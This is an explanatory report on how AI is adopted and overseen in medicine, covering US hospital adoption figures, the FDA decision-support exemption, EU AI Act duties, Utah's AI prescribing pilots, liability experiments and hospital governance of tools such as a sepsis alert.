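Headline figures on the use of AI in medicine combine very different tools. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reported that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices. In the survey, 72% had built at least one use into their work, and the other 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Even 72% may be too high, because participation was voluntary and physicians interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

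| Use of AI in the United States | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with predictive AI in their records | 71% | 2024 |
| Hospitals with generative AI in their records | 31.5% | 2024 |
| Hospitals on Epic records with AI that drafts notes from conversations | 62.6% | June 2025 |
| Physicians using AI to summarise research and standards of care | 39% | early 2026 |
| Physicians using AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes | 28% | early 2026 |
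| Physicians using AI to assist with diagnosis | 17% | early 2026 |

Only 17% of physicians used AI to help with diagnosis, the task at the centre of the argument over who should decide, up from 12% in 2024. The share using it to summarise research grew much faster, from 13% to 39%. These summaries can also influence a diagnosis, so the two categories overlap. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reports OpenEvidence's estimate that 40% of US doctors use its chatbot every day. That seems high, since only 39% of physicians in the survey used any AI for research summaries at all.

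The first row comes from ASTP (2025), the US government office for health information technology, and covers software that calculates a risk score or sorts people into groups. Some of these models predict which patients will deteriorate, but others help with billing and scheduling, so 71% is not the share of hospitals that use AI for clinical decisions. Healthcare Dive reports that 86% of hospitals belonging to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, the share was 90% among hospitals that used the leading supplier of records systems and 50% among the rest. Many hospitals probably adopt whatever comes with their records system, because somebody else has already done the connection work that delayed the NHS.

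In a study of US hospitals, 31.5% already had generative AI and 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year. Becker's Hospital Review's headline, *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, combines the two groups. The study classed the remaining 43.7% as delayed adopters, TechTarget reports. The NHS programme is a reason to treat hospitals' adoption plans with caution.

Note-taking tools listen to the consultation and draft the record for the clinician to check. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) counted 1,744 adopters among the 2,784 hospitals that use record software from Epic, the largest US supplier. A hospital counted as an adopter if its parent system had installed a tool or was installing one, so some may not have had a working tool yet. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased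 ROI* describes a more recent survey of US health systems that put adoption of note-taking tools at 68%.

These tools avoid several of the obstacles that AI Consult faced. They don't interrupt clinicians with alerts or require them to change a decision, and the clinicians who have to use them benefit directly because they type less. Decision support, by contrast, mostly benefits patients, while the hospital that pays for it may get longer visits.

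Hospitals in a stronger financial position were more likely to adopt AI note-taking tools. After adjustment for other differences, 67.6% of the Epic hospitals with the strongest operating margins had adopted one, compared with 58.0% of those with the weakest. Hospitals with more work per employee also adopted more often. Adoption differed more by ownership, with adjusted rates of 70.2% for non-profit hospitals, 45.0% for government hospitals and 28.8% for for-profit hospitals. The low for-profit rate is surprising if the tools pay for themselves, as many executives said in a survey that Fierce Healthcare describes, because for-profit hospitals would then have good reason to adopt early. They may doubt the savings, or a few large chains may have decided to wait, which would lower the rate for all their hospitals at once.

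## What regulators require of the human who reviews the AI

In the United States, a company may sell some diagnostic software without a regulator's permission if a clinician can check the basis of its advice. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. It relies on the assumption that clinicians who can see the reasons for a recommendation will use their own judgement and stop the bad ones. The European Union's AI Act relies on a similar assumption. Utah, by contrast, has agreed that two companies' AI systems may eventually issue some prescriptions without a doctor seeing them first.

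Suppose an AI gives wrong advice for 50 of every 1,000 patients. A qualified reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 through, and one who catches 20% lets 40 through. Both would satisfy a rule that requires only a qualified reviewer and a readable explanation. To tell them apart, a regulator would have to measure how many errors reviewers catch and how much correct advice they reject.

### The American exemption

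The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including a good deal of medical software. Decision support falls outside the definition of a device only if its maker intends it to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
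3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, corrects one issued three weeks earlier. It is guidance, so companies may meet the law in other ways.

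For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that a company describe who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, and how the company developed and tested it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and identify any that are missing. A company can do all this without measuring whether clinicians catch the software's errors. The FDA adds that some developers may need usability tests. Testing whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation sets an easier standard to meet than testing whether they actually do.

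The FDA reasons that automation bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has no time to weigh other information, and concludes that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may therefore go unregulated, while software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours may not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

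The time limit is sensible, but it doesn't help a clinician who has time and still accepts bad advice, as some physicians in the Lahore trial did. More explanation may not help, since it can also make wrong advice more persuasive.

The third condition excludes software that directs the clinician's judgement. Software may offer a list of options. In practice, it may also give a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, because the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules in that case. Physicians in the sepsis experiment did at least as well with one recommendation as with a list, although a list may seem more likely to keep the clinician thinking.

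### Two products taken through the test

The table shows how regulators would probably treat AI Consult (Penda Health's LLM assistant) and Vara MG (the German mammogram reader) if their makers sold them in the United States.

| Condition | AI Consult | Vara MG |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analyses no image or signal | Met | Not met |
| 2. Uses medical information | Probably met | Not met |
| 3. Supports the clinician's judgement | Met for most comments, doubtful for urgent alerts | Not met |
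| 4. Lets the clinician review the basis | Doubtful | Makes no difference |

AI Consult reads typed notes, test results and single measurements such as temperature and pulse. The FDA generally treats single measurements as medical information, but software that analysed hourly readings would fail the first condition because it would be analysing a pattern. The second condition also covers guidelines, such as the Kenyan ones in the model's instructions, but the FDA expects independently verified sources. An LLM also draws on a large amount of text that nobody has verified in this way.

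Whether AI Consult meets the third condition depends on the comment it makes. In one FDA example of software the agency would not regulate, the software suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a clinician to review and revise. Much of AI Consult's advice fits that description. But software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm remains a device, and a red alert about an infant with low oxygen is much closer to the sepsis alarm.

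The fourth condition is the hardest for an LLM to meet. The FDA describes a program that ranks treatments for depression. It fails the condition because it doesn't supply the full reports of the studies it used or identify those that best match the patient. GPT-4o cannot reliably trace a suggestion to the texts it learned from, and the reasons it gives may not reflect how it reached its answer. Penda could improve its case by showing the officer which guideline supports each comment. Covington lists AI among the subjects the FDA left out of the guidance, so how much of this would be enough is uncertain.

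A US seller could strengthen its claim to the exemption by removing the urgent alerts. The company might then avoid FDA review, but clinicians would lose what may be the most valuable part of the tool.

Vara MG fails the first condition because it analyses images, and the third because it marks suspicious regions, which the FDA considers a specific diagnostic output. It would be a device even if two radiologists read every mammogram and its output came with a perfect explanation. One advantage of regulation is that makers of image-reading software often support their applications with reader studies, which test the radiologist and the software together and are not required for exempt products.

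The type of data therefore largely determines whether anyone tests clinicians and AI together, although clinicians follow bad advice based on text as well as on images. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Many US physicians now consult chatbots that have not been through a device review.

### Oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the company that makes a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also explicitly requires the maker to enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people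 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties go further than the American exemption, because they apply to the hospital as well as the product and require a person with the power to reject the AI's output. But awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in the Lahore trial. The article also mentions only over-reliance, so a hospital that taught its staff to distrust all AI advice might comply while losing much of the benefit of correct advice.

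The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading. A regulator might ask a maker to show that radiologists using its software catch a given share of its errors, and treat falling short of that share as a design fault. The article sets no such figure, so a maker could argue that a clear display, a training course and an override button are enough.

In the EU, an AI medical device that an independent body must assess before sale has to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as the medical device regulations. This was unclear until a political agreement of May 7, 2026 confirmed it, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. (IVDs are tests on samples such as blood.) Makers won't need two certificates, because the same assessment can cover both laws, as the software company IntuitionLabs explains.

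The agreement also postponed the high-risk duties:

- **December 2, 2027** is the date for uses on a separate list in the Act, known as Annex III.
- **August 2, 2028** is the date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

The 2028 date therefore applies to an image reader such as Vara MG. It is 12 months later than the original deadline, according to *EU AI Act Medical Device August 2028 Deadline* (Chen, 2026). Hospitals should still check the earlier date, because Annex III includes some health uses, such as systems that sort emergency patients by urgency.

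Team-NB, which represents the bodies that certify medical devices, complains that one extra year does not make up for the nearly two years in which legislators did little to let countries authorise certifiers for the AI Act. If too few certifiers are ready by 2028, the queue for certificates could delay good products as well as bad ones. Until 2028, the device regulations still apply, but Article 14 of the Act does not.

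Under both American and European law, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. A general-purpose chatbot may therefore not count as one, even when a doctor pastes a case into it and relies on it more than on any certified product.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. It regulates AI with a medical purpose as a medical device, under rules that predate LLMs. A commission led by NHS doctors published proposals for a new framework on September 10, 2026. According to the government's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the proposals are meant to give patients faster access to AI while keeping safeguards in proportion to the risk.

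The proposals are advice to the government, so they don't yet change what a reviewer must do. Much of that is decided locally. For example, the English chest-imaging programme requires staff to read the image before they open the AI's result, a rule that is at least meant to change how people review.

### Utah's refill pilot

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax particular state rules for one company while it watches the results. In January 2026 it made a 12-month agreement of this kind with Doctronic, a health technology company (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The agreement ends around January 2027 unless the state extends it.

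The pilot covers drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, and a licensed professional must have already prescribed the drug. The patient asks Doctronic's system for a refill of 30, 60 or 90 days. If the system approves the refill, it sends the prescription directly to the pharmacy, and the patient pays $4. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, explains that a physician must first review 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system can prescribe alone, and a random sample of about 10% of renewals is reviewed for safety.

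This is closer to a performance test than anything in the American exemption, because the AI has to get through real cases before it works alone. But 250 cases are too few to reliably reveal rare errors. If the system made an average of one dangerous mistake in 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250.

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained to the office that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied the next day and noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the complaint (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

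On May 6, while the pilot was still running, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether Doctronic should need access to the health record held by the patient's usual clinic. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the information available in the pilot with what clinicians across the United States normally have when they renew a prescription. That is the right baseline if the aim is to do no worse than existing care, in which a doctor may know very little about the patient but may also be able to take their blood pressure.

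The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that under such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". It does, but continuous review isn't always better. A physician who glances at every renewal might catch 5% of the errors, while one who studies a tenth of the renewals and catches 80% of the errors in them would catch 8% overall. However, glancing at every renewal can stop a prescription before the patient takes the drug.

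The state's published results are reassuring but limited. Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents so far carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Those ratings come from Doctronic's own comparison of its system with the supervising clinicians. If the clinicians saw the system's decision before making theirs, they may sometimes have agreed because they deferred to it.

### Who reviews the acne prescriptions

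Utah's second programme, announced in October 2026, lets AI start a treatment as well as continue one. Patients with mild to moderate acne scan their faces with Nolla Health's app, which costs $4.99 a month, and answer questions about their medical history. The AI scores the acne and chooses from eight approved topical treatments.

News reports disagree about the doctor's role. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still review every case. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes three stages instead:

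1. Doctors review the first 100 prescriptions before they go to the pharmacy.
2. The AI sends prescriptions for the next 400 patients itself, and a physician reviews them each week.
3. After that, a doctor reviews at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) also reports three stages of physician review. WBAP's claim fits the first two stages, in which a doctor reviews every case, although the second-stage review happens after the prescription has gone out. If TechSpot's figures are right, most patients after the first 500 will get a prescription that no doctor reviews.

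The binding terms are in the state's contract with the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It limits the relief to services described in Nolla's proposal and safety protocol, which form Schedule B. The numbers reported in the press apply only if they match that schedule. The contract also states that the relief is not an endorsement of the company's AI.

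The reported stages would catch common errors more reliably than rare ones. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong, the first 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no errors. If the service later wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month, 10 of them wrong, a 10% sample would contain one of the 10 on average, and none in about a third of months. Missing those errors may be acceptable for creams whose side effects, according to Nolla's chief executive, are limited to local irritation or dryness. Treating something else as acne would be a more serious error.

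Utah can relax its own laws but not federal ones, and the contract leaves federal law in force. The FDA considers software that makes recommendations to patients a device, so neither pilot qualifies for the exemption for clinicians' software once its software works alone. Nolla's app also fails the exemption's first condition because it analyses photographs taken for a medical purpose. The FDA can choose not to enforce its rules against a low-risk product, but its guidance does not address pilots like these.

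### A licence for autonomous AI

In April 2026, Alon Bergman of the University of Pennsylvania, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a national alternative in *JAMA*, under which autonomous clinical AI would have to earn a licence, much as physicians do. They define such AI as agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case, according to *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026).

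In an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, Bergman described how this would work in a rural clinic that had lost its physicians:

1. The AI takes all three parts of the US medical licensing examination and any relevant specialist exams. It must score at or above the median of recent human candidates.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, like a medical resident, and clinicians review a set number of its cases.
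3. It receives a licence for particular tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. The licence expires after a year or two, and monitoring continues throughout.

Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to run the system. Its certificates would bind the states, which would keep control of matters like supervision and enforcement. Utah's pilots already go further than Bergman's example in one respect, by allowing AI to prescribe.

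Bergman argues that helping existing clinicians work faster cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, and that only AI working with little or no supervision adds real capacity. The Swedish mammography trial is a partial counterexample, because AI reduced the reading workload considerably without removing the radiologist. Primary care may offer fewer such savings.

The exams are the weakest part of the plan. They consist largely of prepared questions, and LLMs do far better on these than with real patients, so requiring a median human score would exclude few leading models. The supervised period is a better test, but it brings back the original problem, because an AI could pass if its supervisors missed its mistakes. The office could guard against this by having some supervisors decide each case before seeing the AI's answer, and by planting errors in the cases supervisors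 review to measure how many they catch.

Licensing software also differs from licensing a person because a model's blind spot can affect every clinic that uses it, not just one doctor's patients. Developers may also replace a model several times before its licence comes up for renewal. Bergman's limits on setting and duration reduce both problems, but a substantial update would need a new test, and someone would have to decide what counts as substantial.

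There are legal objections too. In the United States, the FDA regulates devices and the states license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, and fears of confusion between regulators. Bergman wants Congress to settle the matter by statute. The AMA's policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence is a political obstacle, although a licence for a few defined tasks would be much narrower than a physician's.

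Eric Bressman, who proposed a similar scheme in 2025, warns that states licensing AI should not let developers set the terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addresses this concern in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Companies may propose the benchmarks for a pilot, but the office and the relevant regulator must approve them, with advice from clinical reviewers. The state then publishes the benchmarks.

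The FDA is considering some of the same ideas. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that an August 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI raises the possibility of competency tests modelled loosely on how clinicians qualify. The paper proposes rating each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Tools for patients might face stricter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

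None of this is policy yet. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that formal rules could take months or years and that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which LLM functions count as devices.

The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For a tool that advises clinicians, this trade-off would be worthwhile only if the monitoring covered the clinicians as well. The company would need to record clinicians' decisions alongside the AI's errors to find out how many of those errors reviewers stopped. For a sample of cases, it would also need to record what the clinician would have decided without the AI.

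## Who answers for errors, and how hospitals supervise the tools

A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. AI mainly complicates the question of breach. A clinician meets the standard of care if a reasonably careful practitioner could have made the same decision in the circumstances, whether or not that decision followed the software's advice. Clinicians therefore risk liability if they accept wrong advice when a careful colleague would have noticed the error, or reject correct advice that a careful colleague would have taken. In the second case, the patient's lawyer can show the court that the software gave the clinician the correct answer.

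In the United States, a lay jury usually decides whether a doctor met the standard of care, after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed medical expert. Legal scholars have worried that either system could discourage good use of AI. Courts tend to favour standard care, so a doctor who followed an unusual but better AI recommendation would be taking a legal risk.

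*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this worry on 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended a standard or nonstandard dose, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

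| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints 60.07 for the physicians' highest rating, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

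US adults rated either dose about 0.4 points more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. The AI's support therefore worked as a partial defence, even though the patient was harmed. It raised ratings of the nonstandard dose by almost 0.8 points among the German physicians, who resemble the experts a German court would appoint, but barely changed them among the German public. Doctors who accepted nonstandard advice got about the same ratings as doctors who rejected it, which gives little support to the scholars' worry. However, participants rated only one cancer case, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate as a jury.

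### What jurors make of a disagreement

Experiments suggest that radiologists are more likely to be found liable for missing an abnormality when they overrule an AI that flagged it than when the AI missed it too. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. According to AZmed, a radiology software company, 72.9% of participants found the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, compared with 50.0% when the AI had also missed it. For a missed lung cancer, the shares were 78.7% and 63.5%.

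Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When told that half of its flags were false alarms, only 48.8% blamed the radiologist for overruling it on the brain bleed. A hospital that has measured its own tool's false alarm rate could present that rate in court.

When the radiologist uses the AI also matters to jurors. In a later experiment by the same group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly called it clear. Among participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient. Among those told that the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical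 liability perception* describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but the counts work out to 41%.

The second radiologist read the scan twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, so the experiment can't show which of these influenced the jurors. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the experiment also leaves open whether a double read would help a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed too. Reading twice takes longer, and there is little evidence that it protects patients from the AI's errors, so a hospital could end up paying for a second read mainly because it looks better in court.

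Jurors also see a biased sample of disagreements. Suppose radiologists overrule 200 AI flags in a year and are right about 196 of them. Only the other four, where the AI was right, can lead to a lawsuit over a missed finding. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have a strong incentive to go along with AI because an override that proves wrong "will be used against you". He said patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-up. If he is right, malpractice law may encourage the automation bias that the reviewing clinician is supposed to prevent.

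### Where hospitals and developers stand

US law generally holds the physician liable for negligence even when AI was involved, according to AJMC (2026). Developers' liability is limited and varies, and hospitals may share the risk depending on the facts. A developer whose product leaves the final decision to a clinician can argue that the clinician's judgement caused the harm. The clinician's ability to review the basis of the advice helps the developer make that argument, and can also keep decision support software outside US device regulation.

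Hospitals' share of liability may grow. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and companies, published guidance for hospitals that use AI. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, point out that courts consider guidance from reputable bodies when deciding what counts as reasonable care. A physician who followed a faulty alert could cite this guidance to argue that the hospital should have tested the alert. A small hospital may be unable to do that testing, although a court might make allowance for its limited resources.

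### An experiment on sharing responsibility

Some scholars argue that clinicians must carry full liability to keep patients safe. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether telling physicians that they carry full liability improves their diagnoses. They recruited licensed hospital physicians through an online platform and gave each one ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam. For each case, the physician made a diagnosis, rated their confidence in it, and then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. If the two differed, the physician could revise theirs.

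The researchers randomized 105 physicians to four groups and analysed 96, after excluding nine who failed attention checks. The control group read nothing about how clinicians and the AI's developers divide responsibility. The second group read that physicians carry full responsibility, and the third read that physicians share it equally with the developers. The fourth, "dynamic" group saw a reminder of accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed.

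| Group (24 physicians each) | Final diagnosis correct | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) | 0.04 |

The confidence gap is the difference between how sure physicians were and how often they were right, so 0 is ideal. The gap in the equal group was probably overconfidence, which would mean its members were right half the time but felt almost 90% sure.

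Full responsibility did not measurably help, perhaps because physicians in the control group already assumed that they were responsible. The other two results are harder to explain. The equal and dynamic groups both agreed with the AI and changed their answers more often than the control group did, with no significant difference between the two. They also started with similar accuracy, yet they finished 22 points apart. The dynamic group must have been much better at choosing when to change its answers.

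The article gives no score for GPT-5.2 alone, so readers can't check this. LLMs usually do well on exam questions. If most of the advice was right, it is strange that the equal group followed more of it than the control group yet apparently did worse.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The physicians knew which arrangement they were in, and none of them faced a real lawsuit. Every group had exactly 24 people, which the simple randomization Liu and Wu describe would produce only about once in 900 tries, so the platform may have filled the groups to a quota. They registered their plan before collecting data but entered the study in a trial registry only afterwards. They tested the wording and timing of a message, so the result is a poor guide to liability law. It better supports having hospitals try a reminder at the moment of disagreement, which requires few resources, though Liu and Wu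 warn that clinicians may come to ignore it.

### One tool, from approval to withdrawal

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight of medical AI relies too much on the individual clinician in the loop, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). A hospital can catch some problems before any clinician has to. The following example uses a sepsis alert with invented figures, and draws on *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, from the Joint Commission and CHAI, and on controls that Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose.

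Before a hospital approves an alert, a committee with clinical, technical, legal and safety expertise asks the seller how it tested the alert, how it looked for bias, and whether it will test or adjust the alert on patients like the hospital's own. The contract should state who monitors the tool and require the seller to announce updates. The committee also checks what the model was built to predict. One algorithm used health spending as a stand-in for medical need and so underestimated how ill Black patients were.

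A hospital tests a sepsis model locally by running it on last year's 10,000 admissions, 300 of which involved sepsis. The alert flags 240 of the 300, along with 1,200 patients who did not have sepsis, so it catches 80% of cases and one flag in six is right. The hospital then compares these rates across wards and patient groups.

In a **silent trial**, the alert runs on current patients, but staff don't see it. This shows whether alerts arrive before doctors start treatment. If doctors had already started treatment in 100 of the 240 cases, the alert could help at most 140 patients a year. The trial also shows the workload, since about four alerts a day, at 15 minutes each, would take an hour of nursing time.

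**Training.** A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to alerts. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend testing how people react to incorrect advice. A hospital could do this in a simulation that includes false alerts and patients whose sepsis the tool misses. Staff also need to know who responds to an alert, who may override it and where to record the decision.

At this stage the hospital must also decide what to tell patients. The guidance recommends notifying them "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtaining consent "where and when relevant". Palmieri and colleagues ask whether every radiology report would then need a disclaimer, and point out that doctors don't ask for consent for each device they use.

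**Monitoring.** The guidance recommends more frequent checks for tools that influence clinical decisions than for those that help with paperwork. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want each measure to have an owner, a limit set in advance and a planned response. For the sepsis alert, their scheme might look like this:

| What the hospital watches | Who answers for it | Response when it passes the limit |
|---|---|---|
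| Share of sepsis cases flagged, by patient group | Developer and the hospital's model owner | Restrict the alert or restore the earlier version |
| False alerts followed, alerts left unanswered | Clinical lead | Redesign the alert, clarify who responds |
| Antibiotic use, waiting times, nurses' workload | Ward and operations managers | Change the threshold or add staff |
| Harm and near misses per 1,000 patients monitored | Safety committee | Suspend, investigate and report |

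AI tools should be retested after an update, and updates are common. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received a new software version. Performance can also drift without an update. In a risk model used across US veterans' hospitals, false positives increased over time.

A useful incident report records the software version, what the alert showed, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. It also includes the number of patients the tool covered, because ten incidents in 1,000 patients is a much higher rate than ten in 100,000. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend sharing reports, with names removed, with an independent body that can look for patterns across hospitals.

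Such reports tend to miss harm that occurs when the AI fails to give an alert. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, explain that if a clinician is reassured by the lack of an alert and misses a diagnosis, the record shows only the clinician's omission. The hospital could fill this gap in the record by storing every risk score, including low ones, and checking them whenever staff review a missed case.

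**Withdrawal.** The hospital suspends the alert after a serious event or when its performance stays outside set limits, and removes it if the developer can't fix the problem. The hospital needs a plan for working without the alert, because nurses who have relied on it may check for sepsis less often themselves.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin call these controls "testable safeguards", but there is little evidence yet that such governance reduces harm to patients. The Joint Commission has not made its guidance a condition of accreditation. In 2026 it launched a certificate for hospitals, as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports. The certificate is voluntary and does not cover individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A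 certified hospital therefore has a process for overseeing AI, but an individual tool, such as its sepsis alert, may still perform poorly.

### How many hospitals test

In 2023, 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give higher figures for 2024:

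| Check | At least some models | All or most models | Respondent did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that evaluated their models in any way rose only slightly, from 80% in 2023 to 82%. The 61% figure is not comparable because it counts only tests on a hospital's own data. The share that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose more, from 63% to 71%.

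The last column is more worrying. About one in six respondents could not say whether anyone checked the models after launch, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Shared responsibility may be part of the reason, since 74% of hospitals held more than one group accountable for evaluation.

Supervising AI is hardest for small hospitals. Palmieri and colleagues note that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and they question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same tests. Hospitals rely on state agencies to license physicians, but no equivalent agency exists for AI. CHAI proposed private laboratories that would vet algorithms for all hospitals. The Biden administration favoured the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it, and critics fear that an industry-heavy group would entrench the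 largest sellers. Shared testing would save work, but each hospital would still have to check workload and timing on its own wards.

### Oversight in a busy clinic

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that a clinician's presence does not by itself make oversight meaningful. Duke Health's *Comment* lists their four conditions for meaningful oversight as knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* calls the second condition "cognitive space", which covers attention as well as time.

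A clinician stops an AI error only if they have time to check the output, recognise the error, feel free to overrule it and can still act in time, so the probabilities of these four multiply. Suppose a clinician sees 30 patients a day, and the AI comments on each one. Checking a comment against the record takes 90 seconds, so checking them all would take 45 minutes a day. The clinician can spare only 15 minutes, so they check a third of the comments. When they check a wrong one, they recognise the error 80% of the time. They feel free to overrule it in 90% of those cases, and in 90% of those there is still time to act.

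- Share of errors stopped = 1/3 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 22%

Another 15 minutes a day would double this to 43%, while training that made the clinician recognise every error they checked would raise it only to 27%. The example assumes that errors are spread evenly across patients, but a clinician who knows where the tool is weak can catch more of them by checking those cases first, so knowledge helps somewhat more than this calculation shows.

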